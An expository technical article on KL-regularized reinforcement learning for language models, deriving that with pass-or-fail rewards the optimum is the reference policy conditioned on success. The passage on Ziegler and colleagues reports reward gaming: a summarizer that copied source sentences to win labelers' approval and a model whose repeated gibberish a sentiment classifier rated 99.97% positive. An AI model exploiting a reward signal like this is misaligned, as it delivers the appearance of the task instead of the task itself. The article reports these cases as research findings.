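# KL-regularized reward maximization as conditioning the reference policy on success

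## Policies, pass-or-fail rewards and the KL penalty

KL-regularized reward maximization is a method for fine-tuning language models by reinforcement learning. The model produces responses, some procedure scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Training maximizes the average score minus a penalty that grows as the model departs from a fixed reference model, usually the one training started from. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures that departure. Developers first used the method on language models to fit them to human preferences, and many now use reinforcement learning, with or without the penalty, on problems where a program can check the answer.

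When the reward is only pass or fail and the KL penalty is weak, the best result of this training is the reference model restricted to the responses that pass. If trained models came close to that ideal, one could predict much of their behavior from the reference model alone.

### Responses, verifiers and expected reward

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability that depends on the prompt and the text so far, and the product of these probabilities along a response is the probability of the whole response. For a given prompt, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over complete responses, called a policy in reinforcement learning. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat fine-tuning entirely at the level of complete responses. A policy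 is written π, and π(y) is the probability it gives to response y. The reference policy, π_ref, is the fixed distribution from which the KL penalty measures divergence.

A verifier is a program that gives a reward of 1 to a response that succeeds and 0 to one that fails, for instance by comparing the final numerical answer with the known one. A policy's expected reward is the average reward over responses sampled from it. When rewards are 0 or 1, this average equals the policy's success probability, the chance that a single sampled response passes. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) states the training goal in these terms. Throughout, p is the success probability of the reference policy, and μ is that of whatever policy is under discussion.

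*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a toy example in which a prompt has only five possible responses, y1 to y5. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. The first three succeed and the last two fail, so the success probability is p = 0.10 + 0.22 + 0.18 = 0.5.

If training maximized only expected reward, a policy that always returned y1 would be optimal, with a perfect score of 1. So would a policy that always returned y3, or any mixture of y1, y2 and y3. Dymetman calls this a degeneracy, because infinitely many policies reach the maximum and expected reward doesn't distinguish among them. Korbak and colleagues describe a more severe problem with graded rewards. If one response has the single highest reward, the optimal policy puts all its probability on that response, and the model no longer produces varied text. They stress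 that this happens even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. A pass-or-fail reward doesn't require this collapse, since all successes receive the same reward, but it doesn't prevent it either.

### KL divergence and its two directions

For two distributions P and Q over the same responses, the KL divergence is

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) ),

where the sum runs over all responses. It is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are identical. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The formula averages the log-ratio of the two probabilities over responses drawn from P, the distribution named first, and the order therefore matters.

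For the same five responses, the policy S = (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0) never fails and gives each success exactly twice its reference probability. Each of the first three terms in KL(S || π_ref) is therefore S(y) log 2, and the last two are zero because 0 log 0 = 0 by convention. The total is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. For any verifier, restricting the reference policy to its successes and rescaling gives a KL divergence of −log p, where p is the reference policy's probability of success. If the reference succeeds one time in a hundred, the divergence is still finite, at about 4.6 nats.

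In the reverse order, KL(π_ref || S) is infinite because y4 contributes the term 0.25 log(0.25/0). A KL divergence is infinite whenever the first distribution can produce even one response that the second cannot.

For a policy π and a target distribution T, reverse KL to the target is KL(π || T) and forward KL is KL(T || π). Reverse KL is large when the policy puts probability on responses that are unlikely under the target, and forward KL is large when the policy puts too little probability on responses that are likely under the target. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reverse KL to the reference is a practical penalty because training already samples from the policy, so averaging log π(y) − log π_ref(y) over those samples estimates the divergence without extra data.

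Ordinary language models give every response some positive probability, so their reverse KL to S is infinite. As Dymetman points out, this means they can't be trained by minimizing reverse KL to S directly. Their forward KL to S stays finite.

### The objective and its origin

The KL-regularized objective is

J(π) = E[r] − β KL(π || π_ref),

where E[r] is the expected reward under π and β, the KL coefficient, sets the price of divergence: each nat costs β units of reward. Training averages J over many prompts. Current work on verifiable rewards still starts from the same formula; *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), for example, takes as its typical reference a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning, meaning training on example responses.

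The table scores four policies for the toy case at a low and a high price.

| Policy | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 | y5 | μ | KL to reference | J at β = 0.1 | J at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Failures reduced to a fifth | 0.18 | 0.396 | 0.324 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| S (successes only) | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
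| Always y1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.30 | 0.77 | −1.30 |

At β = 0.1, the policy S scores highest of the four. At β = 1, removing the last failures adds more penalty than reward, and the policy with μ = 0.9 scores slightly higher than the unchanged reference. Always answering y1 has the same expected reward as S but scores lower at both values of β because its KL penalty is larger. The exact optimum at each β is the reference reweighted by exponentiated reward, which none of the four policies matches.

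The objective is older than large language models. Dymetman traces it to papers by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007) on optimal control, in a field called KL-control. There, a controller maximizes task reward minus a penalty for deviating from some prior behavior. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied the objective to neural networks that generate sequences. They trained one network on melodies and another on text descriptions of molecules, kept a fixed copy of each as the prior policy, and then applied reinforcement learning with hand-written rewards such as rules of music theory. Earlier methods had let reinforcement learning overwrite what the network had learned from data. Jaques and colleagues wanted to keep that knowledge and the variety of the output, and they did not trust hand-written rewards enough to optimize them without restraint.

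The same worry was more serious in fine-tuning from human preferences, because a reward model (a network trained to predict which text people will choose) is reliable only on text resembling what its labelers saw. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four candidate texts, trained a reward model on those choices, and then trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on the reward model's scores. The KL penalty kept the policy in the range where the reward model was reliable. Ziegler and colleagues also used it to keep the output varied, and to keep it coherent and on topic, which the labelers' instructions on style did not cover.

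They also tested a model without the KL penalty, using a classifier of positive sentiment as the reward. The model answered different prompts with the same string of fragments, including "easily easily easily!", and the classifier rated this gibberish 99.97% positive. Adding a bonus for randomness produced different gibberish with the same score, so the model needed something to keep it close to ordinary language, not just more variety.

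Two other episodes from the same work show that keeping a policy close to its reference protects fluency much more dependably than content. On summarization, with β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts, the model trained on 60,000 comparisons mostly copied whole sentences from its source. Labelers still chose its output over human-written summaries 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers were checking for copying because it was quick to check. The KL penalty kept the text readable but did not stop the policy from exploiting a weakness in the judgments behind the reward. In the other episode, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward while the penalty still kept the model close to natural language. The model then produced fluent, sexually explicit text whatever the prompt, which was the worst kind of text labelers had been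 told to reject.

The value of β is a poor predictor of how far a policy will move from the reference. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β could end with quite different divergences, and for some experiments they adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at a chosen level. For the sentiment task with human labels, that level was 10 nats on continuations of about 24 tokens. At 10 nats, a typical sampled continuation is about 22,000 times more likely under the trained policy than under the reference (e^10, a geometric average). The policy in the toy case moves much less, by 0.69 nats.

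Lambert reports that most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback still include the KL penalty as of 2026. Using a verifier weakens one reason for the penalty, because a fixed program does not lose accuracy on unfamiliar text the way a learned reward model does. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) notes that some researchers therefore set β to zero. However, a verifier can still pass a bad response, and a pass-or-fail reward still scores all successful responses equally.

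### Policy gradients and one GRPO step

The objective says which policies are better, and training still needs a way to get to them. A model has a vast number of adjustable parameters, and the verifier offers no slope to follow: it returns 0 or 1 for a finished response, with no hint of which small change would have helped. Policy gradient methods work around this by adjusting the probabilities of responses instead of the responses themselves. Sample a response, look at its reward, and shift the parameters so as to make that response more likely in proportion to the reward. In symbols, the gradient of expected reward is

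∇E[r] = E[ r(y) ∇ log π(y) ],

and an average over sampled responses estimates the right-hand side. The simplest such method, REINFORCE, dates from 1992.

The raw gradient estimate is noisy. With rewards of 0 and 1, a failed sample contributes nothing and every success raises its own probability, however easy the prompt. Subtracting a baseline, a typical reward for that prompt, reduces the noise considerably. Responses with rewards above the baseline then become more likely, and those with rewards below it become less likely. A baseline that does not depend on the sampled response leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because probabilities sum to 1 and so the terms it adds cancel on average. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm Ziegler and colleagues used, learns its baseline with a second network, which in language-model training is often about as large as the policy.

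*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops that network and computes the baseline from the samples. For each question, the current policy generates a group of responses (64 in the *DeepSeekMath* experiments), and a reward model or verifier scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage, which applies to every token of that response. A gradient update then raises the probability of responses with positive advantage and lowers that of the others, while a clipping rule removes the incentive to move token probabilities far in one update.

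If a group of eight responses contains two successes, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success receives an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. With six successes, each success receives +0.58 and each failure −1.73. Each response with the rarer outcome therefore receives an advantage of larger magnitude. If all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so the rewards contribute nothing to the update.

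Training applies the KL penalty when it updates the policy. PPO, as usually applied to language models, subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token, whereas GRPO instead adds an estimate of the divergence to the loss, which the update minimizes. *DeepSeekMath* sets the coefficient to 0.04 and also describes an iterative variant that resets the reference to the current policy at the start of each round. The penalty then measures only how far the policy has moved since the last reset, so over several rounds the policy can move much farther from the original model than any single round's penalty would suggest.

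## The optimum: the reference reweighted by exponentiated reward

PPO and GRPO look for a good policy by sampling and adjusting, but the KL-regularized objective is simple enough to solve on paper. For any β above zero, exactly one policy scores highest. This tilted policy, π_β, multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and then divides by a constant so that the probabilities sum to 1:

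π_β(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

### The derivation

The proof rewrites the objective as a constant minus a divergence. Both terms of J are averages over responses sampled from π, so they fit into one sum:

J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ].

Take out a factor of −β, write r(y)/β as the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), and merge the two logarithms:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] ).

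By the definition of the tilted policy, the expression in square brackets equals Z π_β(y). Substitute that, and use the fact that the probabilities π(y) sum to 1:

J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_β(y) ) = β log Z − β KL(π || π_β).

Only the second term depends on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only at π = π_β, so π_β is the unique maximizer, with a score of β log Z. Dymetman proves the identity in this form for any reward with an upper bound, which keeps Z finite. The identity replaces the objective's reverse KL to the reference with a reverse KL to the tilted policy π_β.

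In the toy case of five responses with β = 1, the three successes each have weight e ≈ 2.72 and the two failures each have weight 1. This gives Z = 0.5 × 2.72 + 0.5 = 1.86, and the tilted policy is (0.146, 0.322, 0.263, 0.134, 0.134). It succeeds 73% of the time and scores log 1.86 = 0.62, compared with 0.53 for the best of the four hand-picked policies. The policy that always returns y1 has a reverse KL to π_β of 1.92, and its score of −1.30 equals 0.62 − 1.92.

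### The normalizing constant and the reference's support

Z is the average of exp(r/β) over responses sampled from the reference. It is a single number for each prompt, so it cancels from any comparison of two responses:

π_β(y) / π_β(y′) = [π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′)] × exp( (r(y) − r(y′)) / β ).

Two responses with equal rewards therefore keep the same odds relative to each other as under the reference, whatever the value of β. Raising one response's reward by β multiplies its odds relative to any other response by e. Adding a constant to every reward changes Z but not the tilted policy. Nobody can compute Z exactly for a real model, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. Training does not need Z, because a constant contributes nothing to the gradient.

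The maximum score, β log Z, lies between the reference's mean reward and the highest reward of any response in its support. It approaches the mean when β is large and the highest reward when β is small. In the toy case, where the mean reward is 0.5 and the highest is 1, the maximum score is 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.93 at β = 0.1.

Because the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability by exponentiated reward, a response with π_ref(y) = 0 keeps probability zero however high its reward. Any policy that could produce it would incur an infinite KL penalty. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, which uses the same objective, explicitly requires the policy to be zero wherever the default policy is zero.

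This formal restriction never affects language models, because they give every response a nonzero probability, but the size of the multiplier can still limit how likely a success becomes in practice. At β = 0.1, the probability of a success relative to a failure is multiplied by e^10, or about 22,000. A success that starts out a trillion times less likely than some failure is then still about 45 million times less likely.

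### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues read the formula for the tilted policy as Bayes' rule. The reference is the prior, a distribution over responses before any evidence comes in. The evidence is an event O, "this response is optimal," which has probability exp(r(y)/β) for response y. The posterior is then

p(y | O) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

and Z is p(O), the chance that a response sampled from the reference counts as optimal. In their example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, exp(r) is that probability itself, and the tilted policy is the reference conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

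Reading exp(r/β) as a probability requires rewards of zero or less, because no probability exceeds 1. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure doesn't qualify, since at β = 0.1 a success would have a "probability" of about 22,000. Subtracting the maximum reward from every reward fixes this and leaves the tilted policy unchanged. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, notes that this works for any reward with an upper bound. *Optimization Algorithm for Feedback and Feedforward Policies towards Robot Control* (2021) writes the shifted version as exp((r − max r)/τ), with τ in place of β. One can also treat exp(r/β) as a weight instead of a probability. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines the event's probability only up to a constant factor.

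After the shift, a success is "optimal" with probability 1 and a failure with probability exp(−1/β). O is therefore softer evidence than learning that a response had passed the verifier, which would rule out every failure. It is like a positive result from a test that never misses a success but wrongly flags 37% of failures at β = 1 and about 0.005% at β = 0.1.

Rejection sampling can sample exactly from the tilted policy. It draws responses from the reference, keeps every success, and keeps each failure with probability exp(−1/β). In the toy case at β = 1, it keeps 68% of the draws, and 73% of those are successes. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses the general form of this procedure as a baseline for sampling from a tilted policy without training.

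The analogy with a medical test is limited because the developer chooses β, whereas data can establish a test's error rate. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view so far gives little guidance on such choices.

On this reading, training is variational inference: one approximates a posterior that is too hard to compute by searching a manageable family of distributions for a close match. Dividing the identity by β, with the shifted rewards, gives

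log p(O) = J(π)/β + KL(π || π_β).

The divergence is never negative, so J(π)/β cannot exceed log p(O). Statisticians call such a quantity an evidence lower bound. Because the left side is fixed, any change to the policy that raises the bound shrinks the divergence from the posterior by the same amount.

### Earlier forms in control theory

The control theorists who first used the objective also solved it. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, Todorov considered a system that moves at random among a finite set of states. A controller may rescale the transition probabilities, but this adds a cost equal to the KL divergence from the uncontrolled ones. The optimal controller multiplies each uncontrolled probability by exp(−v), where v is the lowest expected total cost from the next state onward, and renormalizes.

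The problem is called "linearly solvable" because z = exp(−v) satisfies a linear equation. At each state, z equals exp(−state cost) times the average of z over the next states under the uncontrolled dynamics. The usual equation for an optimal controller contains a minimum over actions and rarely has a closed-form solution. The KL penalty also keeps the problem from being trivial. Without it, as *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) observes, the best controller would send the system to the lowest-cost state with certainty. Korbak and colleagues describe the same collapse for language models.

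Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, worked with whole trajectories, which play the role of complete responses. They wrote the total cost as a single KL divergence and found that the optimum is the free dynamics times the exponentiated negative costs, divided by the normalizing constant Z. In one example, a tower of four blocks on a ring of four positions only has to end up on the opposite side, and individual states carry no cost. They fixed the end state and computed the distribution of random block moves given that end, which is already conditioning a reference on success. Because left and right are symmetric at the start, the solution gave both directions equal probability for the first move.

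Levine's tutorial groups this work under the name "control as inference." It conditions on an optimality event at every time step. Its prior over actions is uniform, so the KL penalty becomes a bonus for randomness. A different prior can be included by adding a term to the reward. Korbak and colleagues used a pretrained language model as the prior.

Levine also shows that plain conditioning goes wrong when the environment is random, because it raises the probability of everything that contributes to success, including lucky outcomes. Suppose action A always earns 0.8, while action B earns 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. With β = 0.1 and equal prior probabilities, A has a weight of e^8 ≈ 2,981 and B a weight of 0.2 × e^10 + 0.8 ≈ 4,406. Conditioning favors B by about 60 to 40, although B's expected reward is a quarter of A's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026)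 calls this optimism an artifact of exact inference. Holding the environment's probabilities fixed and optimizing only the policy corrects the problem, reducing B's share to about 0.25%.

This problem does not arise when a model writes a response by itself, because adding a token to a text has only one possible result. It would arise if we treated a transcript that included replies from a user or a search engine as the response, and conditioned all of it on success.

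### Is reinforcement learning the wrong frame?

Korbak and colleagues use the equivalence to argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong formal framework for fine-tuning language models. Their argument starts from the collapse under plain reward maximization. The KL-regularized objective can be described as ordinary reward maximization only if the reward is redefined as r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which depends on the policy being trained.

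They then offer what they call a double dissociation, in which reward maximization without divergence minimization leads to degenerate text, but divergence minimization without reinforcement learning works well. Their example of the latter is Generative Distributional Control, which minimizes forward KL to a target and gets results comparable to those of KL-regularized training. They infer that the divergence accounts for the success and that "reinforcement learning" is only a redescription. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) extends the argument by presenting reinforcement learning from human feedback as a special case of distribution matching, a strictly more general approach.

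J(π) and −β KL(π || π_β) differ by a constant, so they have the same gradients and rank policies in the same order. The results of training on this objective therefore cannot be evidence for one description over the other, and the identity does not support such a strong conclusion.

The dissociation is also incomplete, because Generative Distributional Control does not maximize reward but its target still encodes which responses are desirable. Without the reward, the target π_β would be the reference itself, leaving nothing to train. The argument from collapse applies to reward maximization without a penalty, and control theorists had been including the penalty in their objectives for more than a decade. Choosing the desired distribution first and then a way to approximate it is still good practical advice. Korbak and colleagues point out that this separates a badly chosen target from a poor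 approximation to a good one.

The second kind of failure limits what the equivalence can explain. The divergence view explains why the target policy keeps the original model's fluency and diversity, but not why the trained model would, although Korbak and colleagues credit it with explaining why KL-regularized training preserves these properties. The target is the tilted policy π_β, which is the optimum over all distributions, and they acknowledge that a network with a fixed set of parameters may be unable to represent it. Dymetman shows that, within any restricted family, maximizing J selects the member with the smallest reverse KL to π_β, but even that member may be far from π_β.

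A policy's shortfall in the objective is β times its divergence from the target, so when β is small, even a policy far from the target can score close to the optimum. At β = 0.01, the toy policy that always returns y1 scores 0.977 against an optimum of 0.993, even though it never returns the other two successful responses. How far real training falls short is an empirical question. Korbak and colleagues note that during training from human feedback, expected reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference, and their view does not explain why.

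### The optimum one token at a time

A language model chooses tokens, not whole responses, so a model that matched the tilted policy would have to do so through its next-token probabilities. For any prefix (the text written so far), let V(prefix) be the average of exp(r/β) over the ways the reference might complete it. Adding up π_β over all responses that begin with a prefix gives π_ref(prefix) V(prefix)/Z. Dividing this quantity for the prefix plus a token a by the same quantity for the prefix alone gives

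π_β(a | prefix) = π_ref(a | prefix) × V(prefix + a) / V(prefix).

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so the optimal policy just multiplies the reference's probability for each next token by V of the prefix it leads to, then normalizes. V of the empty prefix is Z, and V of any prefix is the average of V over its next tokens under the reference, which is Todorov's linear equation again. Reinforcement learning researchers call β log V, which is in units of reward, a soft value. It lies between the average and the best reward from that prefix.

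Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let s be the probability that the reference succeeds from a given prefix. Then V = s exp(1/β) + (1 − s). When β is small, the first term dominates unless s is tiny, so V is nearly proportional to s. The optimal probability of a token is then nearly proportional to its reference probability times the reference's chance of succeeding after it.

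Suppose a response has two tokens. Under the reference policy, the first token is A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. The second token is X with probability 0.1 after A and 0.6 after B; otherwise it is Y. The verifier passes any response ending in X, so the reference succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20.

At β = 0.25, exp(1/β) is 54.6, so V(A) = 0.1 × 54.6 + 0.9 = 6.36 and V(B) = 0.6 × 54.6 + 0.4 = 33.16. Multiplying these values by the reference probabilities gives weights of 5.09 for A and 6.63 for B, which sum to Z = 11.72. The optimal policy therefore starts with A 43% of the time. The same calculation at the second token, where V is 54.6 for a success and 1 for a failure, gives the rest of the row.

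| Policy | A first | X after A | X after B | μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Tilted, β = 1 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Tilted, β = 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Tilted, β = 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.9996 | 0.99997 | 0.9998 |

A response that starts with A can still pass, but the tilted policy halves A's probability because the reference seldom succeeds from there. Blocking Y at the second token would also give a perfect pass rate, but it would leave A at 80% and make AX four times as likely as BX. The tilted policy keeps the reference's ratio of AX to BX, which is 0.08 to 0.12.

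The right probability for the first token thus depends on what the reference would do later. Computing it for a real model means averaging over an enormous number of completions. Rohatgi and colleagues study what happens when a sampler has only an estimate of V. In one of their examples, the reference picks each token uniformly from a, b and c, and a response succeeds if it contains no c. Rejection sampling of complete responses is exact, but 50-token responses would need about 640 million draws per success. With the exact V, a sampler can build a correct response token by token.

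The estimate has to be very good, however. If it is too high by a fraction ε whenever the latest token is a, the sampler chooses a slightly too often at every step, and the excess accumulates. With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 tokens, the average response contains 524 a's instead of 500, about one and a half standard deviations too many. If the estimate is exact but arrives one token late, it has the same value for every candidate next token, so the sampler reproduces the reference with no tilt.

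## Pass-or-fail rewards: the limit is the reference conditioned on success

When every reward is 0 or 1, the weight exp(r/β) takes only two values: e^(1/β) for a success and 1 for a failure. Successes have total reference probability p, so the normalizing constant is Z = 1 − p + p e^(1/β), and the tilted policy succeeds with probability

μ = p e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p e^(1/β)).

Dividing μ by 1 − μ cancels the denominator and leaves the reference's odds of success times e^(1/β). In logarithms,

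log( μ / (1 − μ) ) = log( p / (1 − p) ) + 1/β.

The log-odds of success rise by exactly 1/β, whatever the prompt.

### The optimum at practical coefficients

| β | Rise in log-odds | μ when p = 0.5 | μ when p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.0027 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.957 |
| 0.04 | 25 | 1 − 1.4 × 10^-11 | 1 − 1.4 × 10^-8 |

*DeepSeekMath* used a KL coefficient of 0.04, and *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.001 as a common choice. At 0.04, if the reference solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the ideal policy fails on it about once in 72 million. The ideal policy succeeds less than half the time only when the reference's success rate p is below about 1.4 × 10^-11. GRPO also divides each reward by its group's standard deviation, which is at most 0.5 for rewards of 0 and 1, so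 a coefficient of 0.04 acts more like 0.02 or less.

At these values the optimal policy almost never fails. For p = 0.5, lowering β from 0.04 to 0.001 raises the ideal success rate by about one part in 10^11. The two optima are practically the same policy, so if two training runs with those coefficients turn out differently, the cause is almost certainly the path that training took.

Dymetman recommends choosing a target success rate instead of β, because the value of β conveys so little. Solving the log-odds formula for β converts the target into the β it requires. A target of μ = 0.9 requires β = 0.23 when the reference succeeds 10% of the time and 0.46 when it succeeds 50% of the time. If the reference already succeeds 90% of the time, the required β is infinite. Two base models with different success rates therefore have different targets at the same β. The conversion requires an estimate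 of p, which a batch of samples from the reference can supply unless successes are very rare.

### In what sense the policy converges

The policy S from the toy case has a general form. For any verifier, the conditioned reference is

S(y) = π_ref(y) / p if y succeeds, and 0 if it fails.

Let F be the corresponding policy for failures, with F(y) = π_ref(y)/(1 − p) if y fails and 0 if it succeeds. Tilting multiplies every success by one common factor and every failure by another, so it changes nothing within either group. The tilted policy is therefore a mixture:

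π_β = μ S + (1 − μ) F.

One could sample from this mixture by flipping a coin that lands heads with probability μ, then drawing from S on heads and from F on tails. As β shrinks toward zero, 1/β grows without limit, so μ approaches 1 for any p strictly between 0 and 1, and the mixture approaches S.

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* proves this limit and proposes S as the explicit target for training on verifiable problems. Dymetman's Theorem 3.1 gives the measures of distance that go to zero, and each part is quick to check using the mixture.

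Under the tilted policy, a successful response y has probability μ S(y) and the failures share the remaining 1 − μ, so the probability of each response converges to its probability under S as μ approaches 1. The total variation distance between the tilted policy and S, which is the largest gap in the probability they give to any set of responses, is exactly 1 − μ. With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, any behavior occurs under the tilted policy at a rate within 4.4 percentage points of its rate under S. At β = 0.04, the two rates are practically indistinguishable.

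The forward KL divergence, KL(S || π_β), also goes to zero. Every response that S can produce is 1/μ times as likely under S as under π_β, so the divergence equals −log μ, and μ goes to 1. Dymetman believes this part of the theorem is new.

Reverse KL to S, however, is infinite at every positive β, because the tilted policy can still produce failures, which have zero probability under S. At β = 0.04 and p = 0.5, the tilted policy fails about once in 72 billion responses on average. The infinite value matters when choosing a training loss, but it doesn't indicate a noticeable difference in behavior.

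### The closest policy that never fails

Many policies have a perfect success rate, and S is the one with the smallest KL divergence from the reference. To prove this, take any policy q that never fails. Every response it produces is a success, and for successes π_ref(y) = p S(y). Substituting this into the divergence gives

KL(q || π_ref) = Σ q(y) log( q(y) / (p S(y)) ) = KL(q || S) + log(1/p).

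The last term doesn't depend on q, and KL(q || S) is zero only when q = S. So S is the unique minimizer, and its KL divergence from the reference is −log p nats. In the toy case, always answering y1 gives a divergence of 2.30 nats. Never failing requires 0.69 of these, and dropping y2 and y3 adds the other 1.61. The divergence required to never fail grows slowly as problems get harder, by 0.69 nats each time p halves.

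A similar calculation covers policies that sometimes fail. Let q succeed with probability μ, and let q_S and q_F be its distributions over successes and failures. Then

KL(q || π_ref) = κ(μ) + μ KL(q_S || S) + (1 − μ) KL(q_F || F),

where κ(μ) = μ log(μ/p) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − p)).

The last two terms vanish only if q keeps the reference's proportions within each group. The tilted policy does so, so it has the smallest KL divergence from the reference of any policy with the same success rate, and that divergence is κ(μ). For p = 0.001, κ(μ) is 2.76 nats at μ = 0.5, 5.89 at μ = 0.9 and 6.91 at μ = 1.

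The slope of κ is the increase in the log-odds of success, log(μ/(1 − μ)) − log(p/(1 − p)). At the optimum this slope equals 1/β, because there a small increase in μ raises the penalty by as much as the reward. As μ approaches 1, the slope becomes infinite even though κ itself stays finite, so the optimal policy still sometimes fails for any positive β, however small.

### The tie at β = 0

With β set to exactly zero, the conditioned reference ties with every other policy that never fails. With any positive β, the closest-policy identity gives the difference in score between S and another policy q that never fails:

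J(S) − J(q) = β KL(q || S).

This is positive for every q other than S. In the toy case, S beats "always y1" by 0.064 at β = 0.04 and by 0.0016 at β = 0.001. The margin shrinks toward zero with β but stays positive for every β above zero. The order of operations therefore matters. Finding the optimum for each β and then letting β go to zero leads to S, while setting β to zero first leaves infinitely many optima that the objective can't distinguish. Dymetman notes that taking the limit before comparing two policies destroys the information about which is better.

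S is not exactly optimal at any positive β, because the tilted policy lowers the KL penalty slightly by keeping a small probability of failure. The net gain in the objective is −β log μ, or about 6 × 10^-13 at β = 0.04 and p = 0.5.

Dymetman also notes that the margin between S and q doesn't shrink when measured as a difference in divergence from the tilted policy. For "always y1" it stays at 1.61 nats at every β. This measure gives the same ranking in different units. For training, the size of the margin matters relative to the noise in the reward estimates, and by that comparison a small β makes the tie-breaker very weak. At β = 0 the objective does nothing to preserve diversity, and where training ends up depends on its starting point and update rule.

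### Replacing KL with another divergence

KL is one of a large family of measures called f-divergences. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence of a policy from the reference is

D_f(π || π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y) f( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

Choosing f(t) = t log t gives the usual reverse KL to the reference, and f(t) = −log t gives forward KL. If f is strictly convex, meaning its graph has no straight segments, the optimal policy keeps the reference's odds among equally rewarded responses, as it does with KL.

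The proof compares any policy with a rearranged version of itself. Take a group of responses that all have the same reward. Suppose the reference gives the group total probability P, and the policy gives it m. Now redistribute m within the group in proportion to the reference. The expected reward is the same as before, because every response in the group earns the same. The group's contribution to the penalty was P times an average of f(π(y)/π_ref(y)), weighted by the reference. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, and the average ratio in the group is m/P. Hence

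Σ π_ref(y) f( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ≥ P f(m/P), summing over the group.

The right-hand side is the contribution after the rearrangement. If f is strictly convex, equality holds only if the ratio was already constant across the group. A policy that changes the odds within the group therefore has a larger penalty than the rearranged policy and the same reward, so it cannot be optimal.

For a pass-or-fail reward, the optimum under any such penalty is again μ S + (1 − μ) F, and the choice of divergence affects only the success rate μ. GX-Chen and colleagues give the optimum for a forward KL penalty. With p = 0.5 and β = 0.1, their formula yields a success rate of 0.952, compared with 0.99995 for the usual penalty. They also note that GRPO may have been estimating forward KL by accident. If so, its optimal policy would fail more often than the formula for the usual penalty predicts, but the relative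 probabilities of its successes would be the same.

Strict convexity is necessary because policies can tie without it. For example, total variation distance corresponds to f(t) = |t − 1|/2, which consists of two straight lines. In the toy case, S and the policy (0.60, 0.22, 0.18, 0, 0) both have a total variation distance of 0.5 from the reference, so the penalty would be the same for both. The proof also covers only responses that the reference can produce, but an ordinary language model can produce any response.

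Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have paid too little attention to other f-divergences as a remedy for models that improve on a single attempt while getting worse over many. Changing the divergence may well help in practice. But if the reference stays the same and all successes earn the same reward, Jensen's inequality implies that the optimal distribution over successes cannot be more varied than it is with KL. Any improvement would have to come from how training approaches the optimum, or from a lower success rate at the optimum.

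### When nothing passes, everything passes, or some successes earn more

If p = 0, every response the reference can produce has weight 1. If p = 1, every such response has weight e^(1/β), which normalization cancels. In both cases the tilted policy equals the reference at any β. Conditioning the reference on success also leaves it unchanged when p = 1, but is undefined when p = 0 because no response passes.

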